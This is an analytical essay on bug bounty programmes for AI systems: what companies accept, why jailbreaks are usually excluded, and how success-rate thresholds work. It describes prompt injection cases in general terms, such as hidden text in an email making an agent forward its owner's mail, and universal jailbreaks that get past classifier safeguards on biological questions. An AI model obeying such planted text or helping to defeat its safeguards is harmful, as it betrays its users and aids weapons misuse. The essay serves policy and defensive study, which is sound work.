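# Bug bounty programmes for AI systems: what they find, what they miss, and the risk of spreading ways around safeguards

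## How bug bounties work and why they were extended to AI

A bug bounty programme is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a product, under published or contractual rules. Many software companies run one, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that connects them with independent security researchers. AI developers have adopted the practice. They first paid for reports of ordinary security holes in their websites and accounts, then for ways to hijack AI agents (models that act on a user's behalf, such as by reading mail or running programs). Since 2024 they have also paid for ways around the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with weapons.

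Companies designed bug bounties around software flaws. A model that gives dangerous advice when a user words a request cleverly has a different kind of fault, and experts disagree about how much bounties can help with it.

### The life of a report

Suppose an online shop has a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices. The shop's published policy sets the scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of flaw that the programme accepts. If the scope includes customer accounts but not the servers of the company that handles card payments, a researcher may probe the accounts but must leave the payment servers alone. The policy also sets rules of conduct. OpenAI, for example, asks researchers to use only their own accounts unless it permits otherwise. It also asks them to stop, report at once and delete all copies if a flaw exposes other people's data.

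A policy may add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within the rules. The promise binds only the company that makes it, as Walshe explains in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*. If a test strays onto the servers of another company, such as a payment provider, that company can still sue.

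The researcher opens two accounts of her own, finds that one can see the other's invoices, and sends in a report with the steps to repeat it. Then comes triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. For the invoice flaw this may take minutes. An engineer follows the steps, sees the wrong invoice, and searches for an earlier report of the same thing, since programmes as a rule pay only the first finder. Some companies leave part of this work to the platform for a fee. Of the 22 organisations with a bounty in Walshe's survey, 12 used a platform, and seven of those let the platform's staff run some or all of the process. (The sample is small: he wrote to 950 organisations and 39 answered.)

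The organisation running the programme then rates the flaw's severity. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which ranks flaws by a fixed set of properties. More severe flaws generally earn higher payments. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it offered from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. In the HackerOne records that Walshe collected, the largest payment for a flaw in the top severity class was $200,000, compared with $15,000 in the class below it.

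The researcher publishes the flaw only after the shop has repaired it. Security people call this coordinated disclosure, which means telling affected developers first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. A published flaw can receive a number in a public register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that everyone who discusses it is referring to the same flaw.

### Bounties and their neighbours

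People often mention bug bounties alongside several other arrangements that bring in outsiders to look for faults. These arrangements differ in who decides what to test and in what the payment is for.

| | Who chooses the tests | Who gets access | Who earns what | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty programme | The researcher, within the scope | Anyone, or researchers by invitation | The finder of a valid flaw earns a reward, usually tied to severity | The company, and perhaps the public later |
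| Vulnerability disclosure policy | The researcher, within the scope | Anyone who can use the product | Nobody has a claim to money; some companies give thanks or small gifts | The company, and perhaps the public later |
| Red teaming | The company and the testers it engages | The testers, usually before release | Testers earn a fee for the work, whatever they find | The company, which may publish a summary |
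| Prize contest | The organiser sets the task, entrants choose the approach | Entrants, for a limited time | The entries that meet the criteria or please the judges win | The organiser, and often the public |
| Audit | The auditor, against stated criteria | The auditor, with agreed access that may include confidential material | The auditor earns a fee for a judgement, good or bad | Whoever has a right to the reported judgement |

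In practice, the rows of the table overlap. Three of the 16 organisations in Walshe's survey that ran only a disclosure policy sometimes paid researchers without advertising it. An invitation-only bounty with a contract is close to red teaming. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, instead sorts testing by independence: first-party testing is done in-house, second-party testing under contract, and third-party testing independently of the developer. An open bounty is at the independent end, although the company still writes the rules and decides who gets paid.

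Because a bounty pays only for flaws, a company that receives no reports cannot tell whether its product is sound or whether nobody competent looked. An auditor, by contrast, has to record a judgement on each criterion, whether or not they find a flaw.

### Flaws that belong to the model

Like the shop, an AI company has websites and customer accounts, and an ordinary bug bounty covers flaws in them. The model itself has other kinds of flaws.

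A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce an answer it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions, so it is much more useful for a long project than a trick that unlocks a single reply. Prompt injection is text planted by a third party that makes a model act against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant might read a web page containing such text and then send its user's files to a stranger. The distinction matters for a bounty because prompt injection, like the invoice flaw, has a victim who uses the product and an action the victim never authorised, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any harm falls on other people.

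Developers defend against jailbreaks partly by training the model to refuse and partly with a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. They worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and help in making them. How bad a CBRN jailbreak is depends on uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do without it. An answer that repeats a library book gives little uplift, even if it sounds alarming. Nobody can measure uplift just by looking at the output, the way an engineer can spot the wrong name on an invoice.

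### Five conditions that software roughly meets

The scheme works for the invoice flaw because the company and the researcher agree on what a bug is, the researcher can reproduce it on request, and checking the report takes little effort. The company can also fix the flaw, and publishing it is safe after that. Each of these conditions is doubtful for a model that gives probabilistic answers.

Musser and colleagues, who wrote up a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, use a standard cybersecurity definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy is plain for a customer account, but for a model it may exist only as a general wish that the model be helpful and harmless. Their example is face recognition, which sunglasses can defeat. Some people wear sunglasses to evade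 the camera, but most wear them because it is sunny, and the input looks the same in both cases.

Reproducing a reported flaw is also harder. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next. If a jailbreak works on average once in 20 attempts, and the attempts are independent, a triager who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only refusals, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A sensible report would therefore state a success rate. The organisers of a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 asked for statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes, according to Longpre and colleagues. Such reports are feasible but take more work for everybody. Success rates also become outdated, because companies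 update the models behind their services and users cannot see which version they have.

Checking reports is also harder for other reasons. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, which affects which laws apply. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. If the report concerns an answer about a pathogen, the triager also needs a biologist to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it would help anyone. Open programmes also attract beginners. A Bugcrowd representative said in The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* that the first response to OpenAI's bounty was "noisy", with many newcomers who were not yet finding critical issues.

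A programmer can often fix a software bug, such as one that shows the wrong invoice, by changing a line of code. Musser and colleagues trace many AI vulnerabilities to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, where there is no such line to change. Developers may have to retrain the model at considerable expense, which may make it worse at its ordinary work, and in some cases they may find no repair. Workshop participants expected that companies would more often leave systems running with known weaknesses and try to limit the damage. OpenAI gave this difficulty as its reason for excluding model safety issues from its 2023 bounty, saying that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

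If the repair is partial, publishing the method is no longer safe, because it may still work, either as written or with small changes. Publication then creates an information hazard, which is a risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. It is uncertain how many systems such a method will work on. Longpre and colleagues stress that some flaws affect many developers' systems at once, so a repair by one company leaves the others exposed. Musser and colleagues, writing about a wider class of AI systems, observe that attacks may fail to carry over even between versions of the same model. A company that wants to publish has to find out which case applies, which requires testing on systems it may not own.

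The process doesn't always work for conventional software either. Walshe cites earlier research that found a large share of fully disclosed software vulnerabilities still unrepaired, and Musser and colleagues say that disputes over what counts as a vulnerability are not unique to AI. AI flaws also vary in how well they meet the five conditions. A prompt injection that sends a user's files to a stranger is fairly close to the invoice case, at least in how easy it is to tell that something has gone wrong. A jailbreak that produces half-correct chemistry one time in 20 meets almost none of the conditions well.

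### From software to AI

Software vendors and outside researchers were at first antagonists. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), bounties and disclosure rules eased the conflict by paying researchers for their findings and giving companies time to act before the findings became public. Platforms then made it easier for companies and researchers to find each other; Walshe's data on HackerOne programmes begin in 2013. Bounties spread but did not become universal. An industry study of security practice that Walshe cites found that 4% of organisations used them when it first measured this, and that 15.6% of 128 large organisations did by 2021.

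By 2018 and 2019, scholars were proposing bounties for the algorithms of social media platforms. Brundage and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to AI developers in general in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors that treated audits, red teaming and "bias and safety bounties" as separate tools. They suggested experimenting with bias and safety first and left room for bounties on privacy or security, according to VentureBeat's *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice*. They also cautioned that the community of bounty hunters "might be too small to create strong assurances", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *AI experts call for bias bounties to boost ethics scrutiny*. Avin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2020 report, repeated the proposal a year later and added that bounties do not relieve developers of the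 duty to find faults before release. By then Twitter had tried a bounty, in July 2021, on bias in the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures.

OpenAI's *Improving verifiability*, published on its own website in 2020, recommended that AI developers pilot bias and safety bounties. The programme that OpenAI (2023) announced on 11 April 2023 paid for security holes but excluded model safety. Three months later, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies accepted that weaknesses may survive even robust red teaming. They promised the US government either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include their AI systems in their existing bug bounties. A company could therefore keep the promise without paying for jailbreaks. The promise also covered only models more powerful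 than any then on the market.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these voluntary commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), carried by PBS, that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies made voluntary commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

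### What 76 experts said about bounties

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether bounties help, as the commitments had assumed. The survey covered 27 measures that a developer of large models might take, including bounties, and four kinds of risk drawn from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias. Experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and could explain their answers in writing.

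Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, and 76 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 25%. Another 29 started it but did not finish. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who answered, so the sample probably includes few people who have triaged a report. The survey ran in August 2024, when developers had barely started paying for reports of ways around CBRN safeguards, so respondents had almost no track record from such programmes to draw on.

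Uuk and colleagues told survey participants to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a capable regulator oversaw it. Real bounties are mostly voluntary, and the company that pays also judges the reports. The answers therefore concern what a bounty could do at its best, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overstate the practical effect of some measures for this reason.

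The written comments on bounties are more informative than a rating would be, but they are best read as claims that still need testing. Respondents wrote about 120 pages on all the measures. Uuk and colleagues condensed this text by hand and with a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. They reviewed the result but warn that mistakes may remain. The published summaries attribute views to "multiple" experts, "several" or one, without exact counts, and offer no supporting data.

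Multiple experts noted that bounties had proved useful in cybersecurity. According to the summary, respondents also saw them as a cheap way to draw on the knowledge of a crowd and promote accountability. Several thought bounties could help with various risks, particularly by identifying bias, discrimination and weaknesses that might harm democratic processes. The argument from cybersecurity depends on how closely flaws in AI systems resemble security flaws, and the five conditions cast doubt on that resemblance.

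More than one expert raised each of these four objections. Bounties may do little about CBRN risks and critical infrastructure. They might inadvertently teach people how to get around safeguards. They may work less well on subjective or value-laden issues. And they come after deployment, which may be too late for some critical risks.

The objection about value-laden issues conflicts with the praise for bounties as a way to find bias, since bias is the standard example of a harm whose existence or severity people dispute. Both views could be right if a crowd is good at finding possible problems but bad at agreeing which of them deserve a prize. The objection about timing is more about how bounties are usually run than how they have to be run. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, written in the first half of 2023, had already suggested that laboratories invite trusted bug hunters to test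 their internal systems. The report also lends some support to the worry about information hazards. It left open whether bounties would keep doing more good than harm as models grew more capable, because adversarial testing of any kind might then generate more harmful behaviour, though this too was a forecast made before there was much to observe.

Three other remarks each came from a single expert. One feared that a badly implemented bounty could create a false sense of security. Another said that programmes could be vulnerable to scams in some contexts, such as Brazil. Both worries are about execution, which the survey had asked people to take as given, so they may be more common than a single mention suggests. The third expert said that bounties should not substitute for robust, mandated risk assessments and expert auditing. That view is compatible with supporting bounties. It also fits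 the ratings, since the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities include audits before deployment but not bounties.

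## What counts as a bug in an AI system

The experts in the survey were judging bounties in general, but a researcher deciding how to spend a month looks at the scope of one programme, because even an excellent report on an excluded flaw earns nothing. Researchers still find such flaws. In its 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google noted that many researchers were finding bugs outside its scope, jailbreaks in particular. But scope affects which flaws people look for when they want to be paid, and it largely determines what can appear in a programme's results. A company that excludes jailbreaks will reward none, even if its models are easy to jailbreak.

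### What 264 companies accept

The broadest evidence on scope comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They took lists of AI products in nine categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and merged the duplicates to get 264 companies, ranging from developers of large models to makers of chatbots and data-science tools. For each company, they looked for a way to report a flaw on bounty platforms, in a standard contact file that many websites carry, through web searches and on the company's own site.

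A search of 264 companies found policy documents for 168 and no reporting channel for the other 96 (36%). Some of the 96 may have one, but an outside researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss it too. About 40% of the 264 ran a paid bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws, though the share was 48% among companies that provide models. Companies that don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had nothing about AI in its policy but still repaired a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run programs. Another 49 companies that didn't mention AI flaws used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose report forms now include AI flaws as a category. Researchers can send these companies a report, but they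 can't know beforehand whether it is eligible. Seven companies refused AI reports outright, though one of them, Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

In the policies that mentioned AI, Piao and colleagues found 140 statements that a specific kind of flaw was in or out of scope. They sorted the flaws into three groups. System flaws are defined by the outcome, such as someone reading another customer's data or acting without authorisation, whatever the method. Model flaws are defined by the attack, such as prompt injection, jailbreaking or model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times). Feature flaws concern what the product generates, including harmful answers and hallucinations (invented statements presented as fact).

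| Kind of flaw | Group | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to others' data | System | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | System | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | Model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Model | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | Model | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | Feature | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | Feature | 1 | 6 |

With the rarer kinds added, companies accepted system flaws in 29 of 32 statements, model flaws in 40 of 58 and feature flaws in 25 of 50. The numbers for any single kind are small, so the proportions would shift noticeably if one or two companies changed their rules. The category of harmful or insecure output also mixes different problems. One company in the study, Glean, accepts "insecure output handling", a conventional security problem, so the ten acceptances in this category don't mean that ten companies pay for offensive text.

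The groups overlap because one incident can fit several descriptions. If hidden text in a document makes an assistant send out a customer's files, one company may call it prompt injection and another unauthorised access to data. Piao and colleagues observe that companies are more likely to accept a flaw named after the security rule it breaks than one named after a trick or a bad consequence. One interpretation is that AI flaws need no special rules, and that a company should pay for a leak of customer data whatever caused it. In that case, a researcher would do well to begin a report with what the victim lost.

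The counts cover policies only up to August 2025, and both Google and OpenAI have changed their programmes since then. The earliest mention of AI that the study found was in 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product, and changes became frequent only from 2023.

### Accepted flaws and recorded harm

Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, to check whether companies were asking for reports of the things that go wrong. They linked 320 incidents up to December 2024 to companies in their sample (their breakdown by type uses 319). Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them),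 which accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

The mismatch is real, but it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the database depends heavily on news reports and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a fake picture of a politician than a data leak that a company repaired quietly. Many incidents also involve no flaw that a researcher could report, since a person can make a misleading picture with an image generator that is working as designed. The small number of recorded model thefts could mean that defences work or that nobody noticed the thefts. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track harmful content through dedicated channels and share data that outside researchers can study, but they stop short of saying that bounties should cover such content.

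### The rules of four companies

OpenAI has two public programmes. In the Security programme, OpenAI pays nothing for the content of a model's answers unless it also has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. Running code inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the model can run programs, does not count, because OpenAI intends the product to do that. OpenAI also excludes cases where a model pretends to reveal secrets or to run code on a real computer, which spares the triage team reports in which the model invented the evidence of a break-in.

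OpenAI (2026) added the Safety programme on 25 March 2026 for abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Most of the scope concerns agents. It covers text from outsiders that hijacks a user's agent, forbidden actions that agents carry out at scale on OpenAI's website, and other harmful actions by agents if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

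The detailed rules again require a repair. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the company wants a clear set of recommended steps and will not reward "requests for general product improvements". This suits a permission check that an engineer forgot much better than a tendency that came out of training, because an outsider can demonstrate the tendency without knowing how to remove it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 and notes that OpenAI keeps discretion over what it pays.

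Google has paid for reports of flaws in generative AI since October 2023. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied before the company reorganised its AI rewards in October 2025, eligibility depended on whether an attack affected someone other than the researcher. Google accepted hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account and excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. The present programme keeps much of this approach. The most serious of its eight categories covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reports that the maximum reward for such an attack is $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one.

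In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google directs reports about harmful content to the feedback button inside the product instead of its bounty programme. The button records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. This is a sensible way to prevent missing details, but researchers aren't paid for reports made this way.

Microsoft is the most explicit about how it grades prompt injections. Its severity table for AI systems rates one Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating falls to Important. Microsoft lists content problems separately, including CBRN information "not readily available publicly" and unequal treatment of demographic groups. It may investigate these but gives them no severity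 rating. The *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Microsoft's assistant, gives awards only for flaws rated at least Moderate and explicitly excludes content problems. Researchers can still report them under the label "AI derived harm".

Microsoft (2025) widened its bounties in December 2025 under the name "In Scope by Default". Any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable effect on its online services became eligible, even if the faulty code belonged to another company or was open source. The change did not affect how Microsoft treats harmful content, as the Copilot rules show. In those rules, Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. A report of a Copilot jailbreak that originates in the underlying model may therefore go from one public programme that doesn't pay for jailbreaks to another.

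Anthropic runs separate bounties for security vulnerabilities and jailbreaks. Its security bounty covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is open only to accepted applicants and pays only for universal jailbreaks that get past its classifier safeguards on a set of biological questions. The main open programmes generally exclude jailbreaks, but these companies pay for some jailbreaks through other programmes.

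### Why open programmes exclude jailbreaks

Among companies that gave reasons for excluding AI flaws of any kind, Piao and colleagues found that eight cited too little demonstrable impact and seven said the behaviour was to be expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said the flaws could not be patched. Four of these arguments matter most for jailbreaks, and some are stronger than others.

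Google's main argument about harm is that a jailbreak typically affects only the person who performs it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. This argument is convincing for insults and silly role-play. If someone works to make a chatbot swear at him, the company has little reason to pay him for reporting it. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

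The comparison fails when the model supplies knowledge that the user lacked, because a spell-checker does not make a poisoner more capable. Counting affected users also misses the people harmed by a weapon, who were never in the session. Google conceded in the same post that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and said that it planned grants for researchers to study them. The session argument therefore supports excluding most jailbreaks, but it is weak for the few that give dangerous help.

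Companies can better separate the two by asking what the answer adds to information that is already public. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers already available online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. Microsoft's CBRN category uses a similar criterion. A model may still make scattered public facts more useful by selecting and ordering them, but the test at least concerns the harm people are worried about.

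The lack of a complete fix is, on its own, a weak reason not to count jailbreaks as bugs. OpenAI objects that they are not discrete, fixable bugs, and Google similarly remarks that any model may have an infinite number of them. But software companies also ship products that they can't make completely secure, a parallel that Piao and colleagues draw. A report can also improve a classifier even if the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic describes classifiers as one part of a wider set of safeguards that includes access controls, safety training and monitoring, so a developer could use what it learns in several places.

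The stronger version of the argument is that a company could pay for jailbreaks for years without making the next one noticeably harder to find, if the supply is endless and each takes an afternoon to find. Google also says it can't easily tell when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because only the first finder earns a reward. Someone could change the story around a forbidden request, keep the underlying trick and ask for a second reward. This is a serious objection to offering rewards for any jailbreak, but a weaker one to offering them only for universal jailbreaks. The company would still have to decide what counts as new, but it should have far fewer reports to compare.

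**Nobody can reproduce the result reliably.** Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", as quoted by Piao and colleagues. Google explains that if a failure shown in a clear video doesn't reappear, its triagers can't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure "just happens about once every hundred times".

Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce, but so can prompt injections, because the same kind of model generates the text in the same way. Poor reproducibility therefore can't explain why companies accepted prompt injection in ten of 14 statements but jailbreaking in only three of 11. Better record-keeping also helps with the problem. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers for a conversation identifier, which helps staff find the exchange, and a company could ask for the same thing with a jailbreak.

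**There is no security impact.** Asana, which makes work-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". If security means protecting the company's systems and its customers' data, this argument is correct for an ordinary jailbreak, almost by definition. But it settles only which team should handle the report, not whether the company should pay for it. OpenAI showed that these questions are separate by opening a programme for risks that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". That programme still excludes jailbreaks, so OpenAI now has to justify the exclusion with the other arguments, mainly that jailbreaks have no discrete fix.

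These arguments justify excluding jailbreaks in general from an open programme, but not ignoring one that gives detailed and hard-to-find help with a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached much the same view, since they pay for biological jailbreaks under restricted access. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for going further and rewarding examples of substantial uplift in every laboratory's programme. It is persuasive about the harm but gives less attention to duplicate reports and the work of sorting through weak claims.

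### A hijack that works half the time

For text that hijacks a user's agent, OpenAI requires that the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". An attacker doesn't need anything like that rate. Suppose that a hijack succeeds in 2% of tries and that the tries are independent. The chance that all of 100 tries fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

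1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. The attacker passes even odds at the 35th try. If one success is enough to steal a password, a flaw at one twenty-fifth of OpenAI's threshold can still be very useful.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the attacker is stopped before he succeeds. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of noticing each failure and banning the account. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, even with unlimited attempts. The 5% is invented, but it shows how much detection matters. Bans protect better against jailbreaks, where the attacker uses his own account, than against hijacked agents. Someone who plants text in emails or on a web page works through other people's agents and may have no OpenAI account to lose. The company then has to recognise the planted text or the agent's odd behaviour, and it may repair the flaw before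 the attacker's hundredth try.

Repeated attempts also may not be independent. A hijack might work every time on the 2% of users who have a certain setting switched on, and never on others. A hundred tries against one randomly chosen person would then have only a 2% chance of any success, while one try against each of 100 randomly chosen people would have about an 87% chance of working on at least one of them. The danger therefore depends on whether the attacker is targeting a particular person or anyone at all.

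Success rate is a poor measure of severity. A hijack that works 2% of the time, on a page that 10,000 agents read, would succeed about 200 times. One that works half the time but needs a setup that only ten people have would succeed about five times. Under a strict 50% rule, OpenAI could reward the second and reject the first.

A triage team still has good reasons to want some threshold. If a flaw works half the time, five tries give a 97% chance of seeing it, but if it works 2% of the time, the team needs 149 tries for a 95% chance. After engineers try to fix the rarer flaw, the team needs about as many runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the fix worked. Rare failures are also hard to attribute to an attack. An agent may sometimes send a file to the wrong person without any attack, so the team has to check that the planted text makes the mistake more common. Without a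 threshold, anyone could submit a single strange result and leave the company to test how often it happens and why.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50% figure far too high and suggests a much lower one, or perhaps only a single case, because a terrorist group would need just one successful jailbreak. This example doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% figure to hijacked agents and excludes jailbreaks for other reasons. The general point still holds, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. But accepting a single case would go too far, because neither the company nor the researcher could then tell a flaw from an accident.

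OpenAI's detailed rules may be more flexible than its announcement. The essay quotes them as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows the result is not a fluke. This is close to the approach the arithmetic supports. A researcher could submit a log of every attempt, including failures, and the company could accept a lower success rate where a single success would do serious damage. But someone whose attack empties a mailbox one time in five can't tell from the announcement and the rules whether OpenAI would pay.

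### Four reports and where they would go

Four invented reports show how much depends on the choice of programme. Suppose that each company offers the product concerned.

- **A leaked chat history.** A fault in the website lets one customer open another's saved conversations.
- **A hijacked email agent.** Text hidden in an incoming message makes an assistant forward its owner's private mail to a stranger. It needs no click and works in three tries out of ten.
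- **A dangerous answer.** A user gets detailed, hard-to-find advice about a pathogen in reply to one question that the model should refuse.
- **A biased hiring summary.** An assistant describes equally qualified applicants less favourably when their names suggest a particular ethnic group.

The entries below are inferences from the published rules, and every company keeps some discretion.

| Programme | Leaked chat history | Hijacked email agent | Dangerous answer | Biased hiring summary |
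|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security | In scope | Possibly in scope, as a verifiable security impact; may go to Safety | Out; report by form | Out; report by form |
| OpenAI Safety | Belongs to Security | In scope by type, but below the 50% threshold | Out as a jailbreak, barring a case-by-case exception | Probably out |
| Google AI programme | In scope, or passed to another Google programme | In scope | Out; use product feedback | Out; use product feedback |
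| Microsoft Copilot | In scope | In scope, probably Critical | No award; may be investigated as CBRN content | No award; may be investigated under fairness |
| Anthropic security bounty | In scope | Uncertain | Out; report by email | Out; report by email |
| Anthropic Model Safety | Out | Out | Out, because one answer is not a universal jailbreak | Out |

The chat history case is an ordinary software flaw that happens to be in an AI product, so it is easy to classify. The programmes would differ more over the email agent. Microsoft's rating would depend mainly on what the attacker gains and on the fact that the attack needs no click, whereas under OpenAI's announcement the seven failures in ten would also count. Anthropic's position is harder to predict. Its security bounty is for flaws in infrastructure and code, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its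 models. A researcher would have a better case if she could show that the software around the model had given the agent a permission it should never have had.

Eligibility can also depend on the type of account. Microsoft's consumer Copilot programme accepts tests with a personal account. Microsoft ran a separate programme for the workplace version from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. The same hijack in an office mailbox could still be eligible outside those dates under "In Scope by Default", if Microsoft agreed that it was critical.

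The researcher would earn nothing from any of the six for the dangerous answer as it stands. She might earn a good deal if OpenAI made an exception, or if a private programme had admitted her and she developed her method until it worked across a whole set of biological questions. This gives researchers a reason to make a jailbreak more powerful before they report it, which matters when judging restricted programmes.

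The hiring summary is the least likely to earn a reward. It harms job applicants, who may never have used the product, and the researcher would need to compare many summaries before she could tell bias from chance. She would also struggle to propose the discrete fix that OpenAI asks for. Skyscanner, a travel search company, is more receptive and gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias, according to Piao and colleagues.

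## What open programmes and public contests find

Once a company has decided which flaws it will pay for, the results depend on who looks for them and how much they can expect to earn. One of OpenAI's two public programmes has given about 400 rewards, and the other has given six. These counts are hard to interpret without some idea of what a crowd is good at finding.

### Why a company adds a crowd to its own team

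A company's own security engineers usually know the product better than outsiders do. Outsiders still find things the engineers miss, because there are more of them and they know different things. Suppose only someone familiar with an obscure file format would notice a certain flaw, that one researcher in 200 has this knowledge, and that such a person would find the flaw half the time. A researcher picked at random then has a 0.25% chance of finding it. A team of five has a chance of 1 − 0.9975⁵, or about 1.2%, while a crowd of 500 has a chance of

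1 − 0.9975⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.71,

or 71%. The company could hire an expert in the format, but only if it already knew that the format mattered.

This arithmetic depends on the researchers working independently and knowing different things. If all 500 start from the same well-known checklist, most will submit duplicates of what the fastest one found.

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) provided early evidence from ordinary software by examining three years of rewards for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Each programme cost about as much as one member of the browser's security team and found many more flaws than one person was likely to find. They estimated that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring expert researchers, but that range is too wide to be of much use beyond showing that bounties were better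 value. Besides the rewards, a company also has to pay staff to sort through the reports.

Using data from HackerOne, Maillart and colleagues found in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (2017) that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that a company can hardly raise rewards fast enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore have good reason to move on to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws remain. To keep reports coming, a company has to attract new people or give the existing ones something new to test.

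Companies like paying only for results, but this leaves researchers unpaid for any week in which they find nothing. Walshe modelled hackers' activity on bounty platforms and concluded that taking part was not viable for significant numbers of them, even in the short term.

### Three years of security rewards at OpenAI

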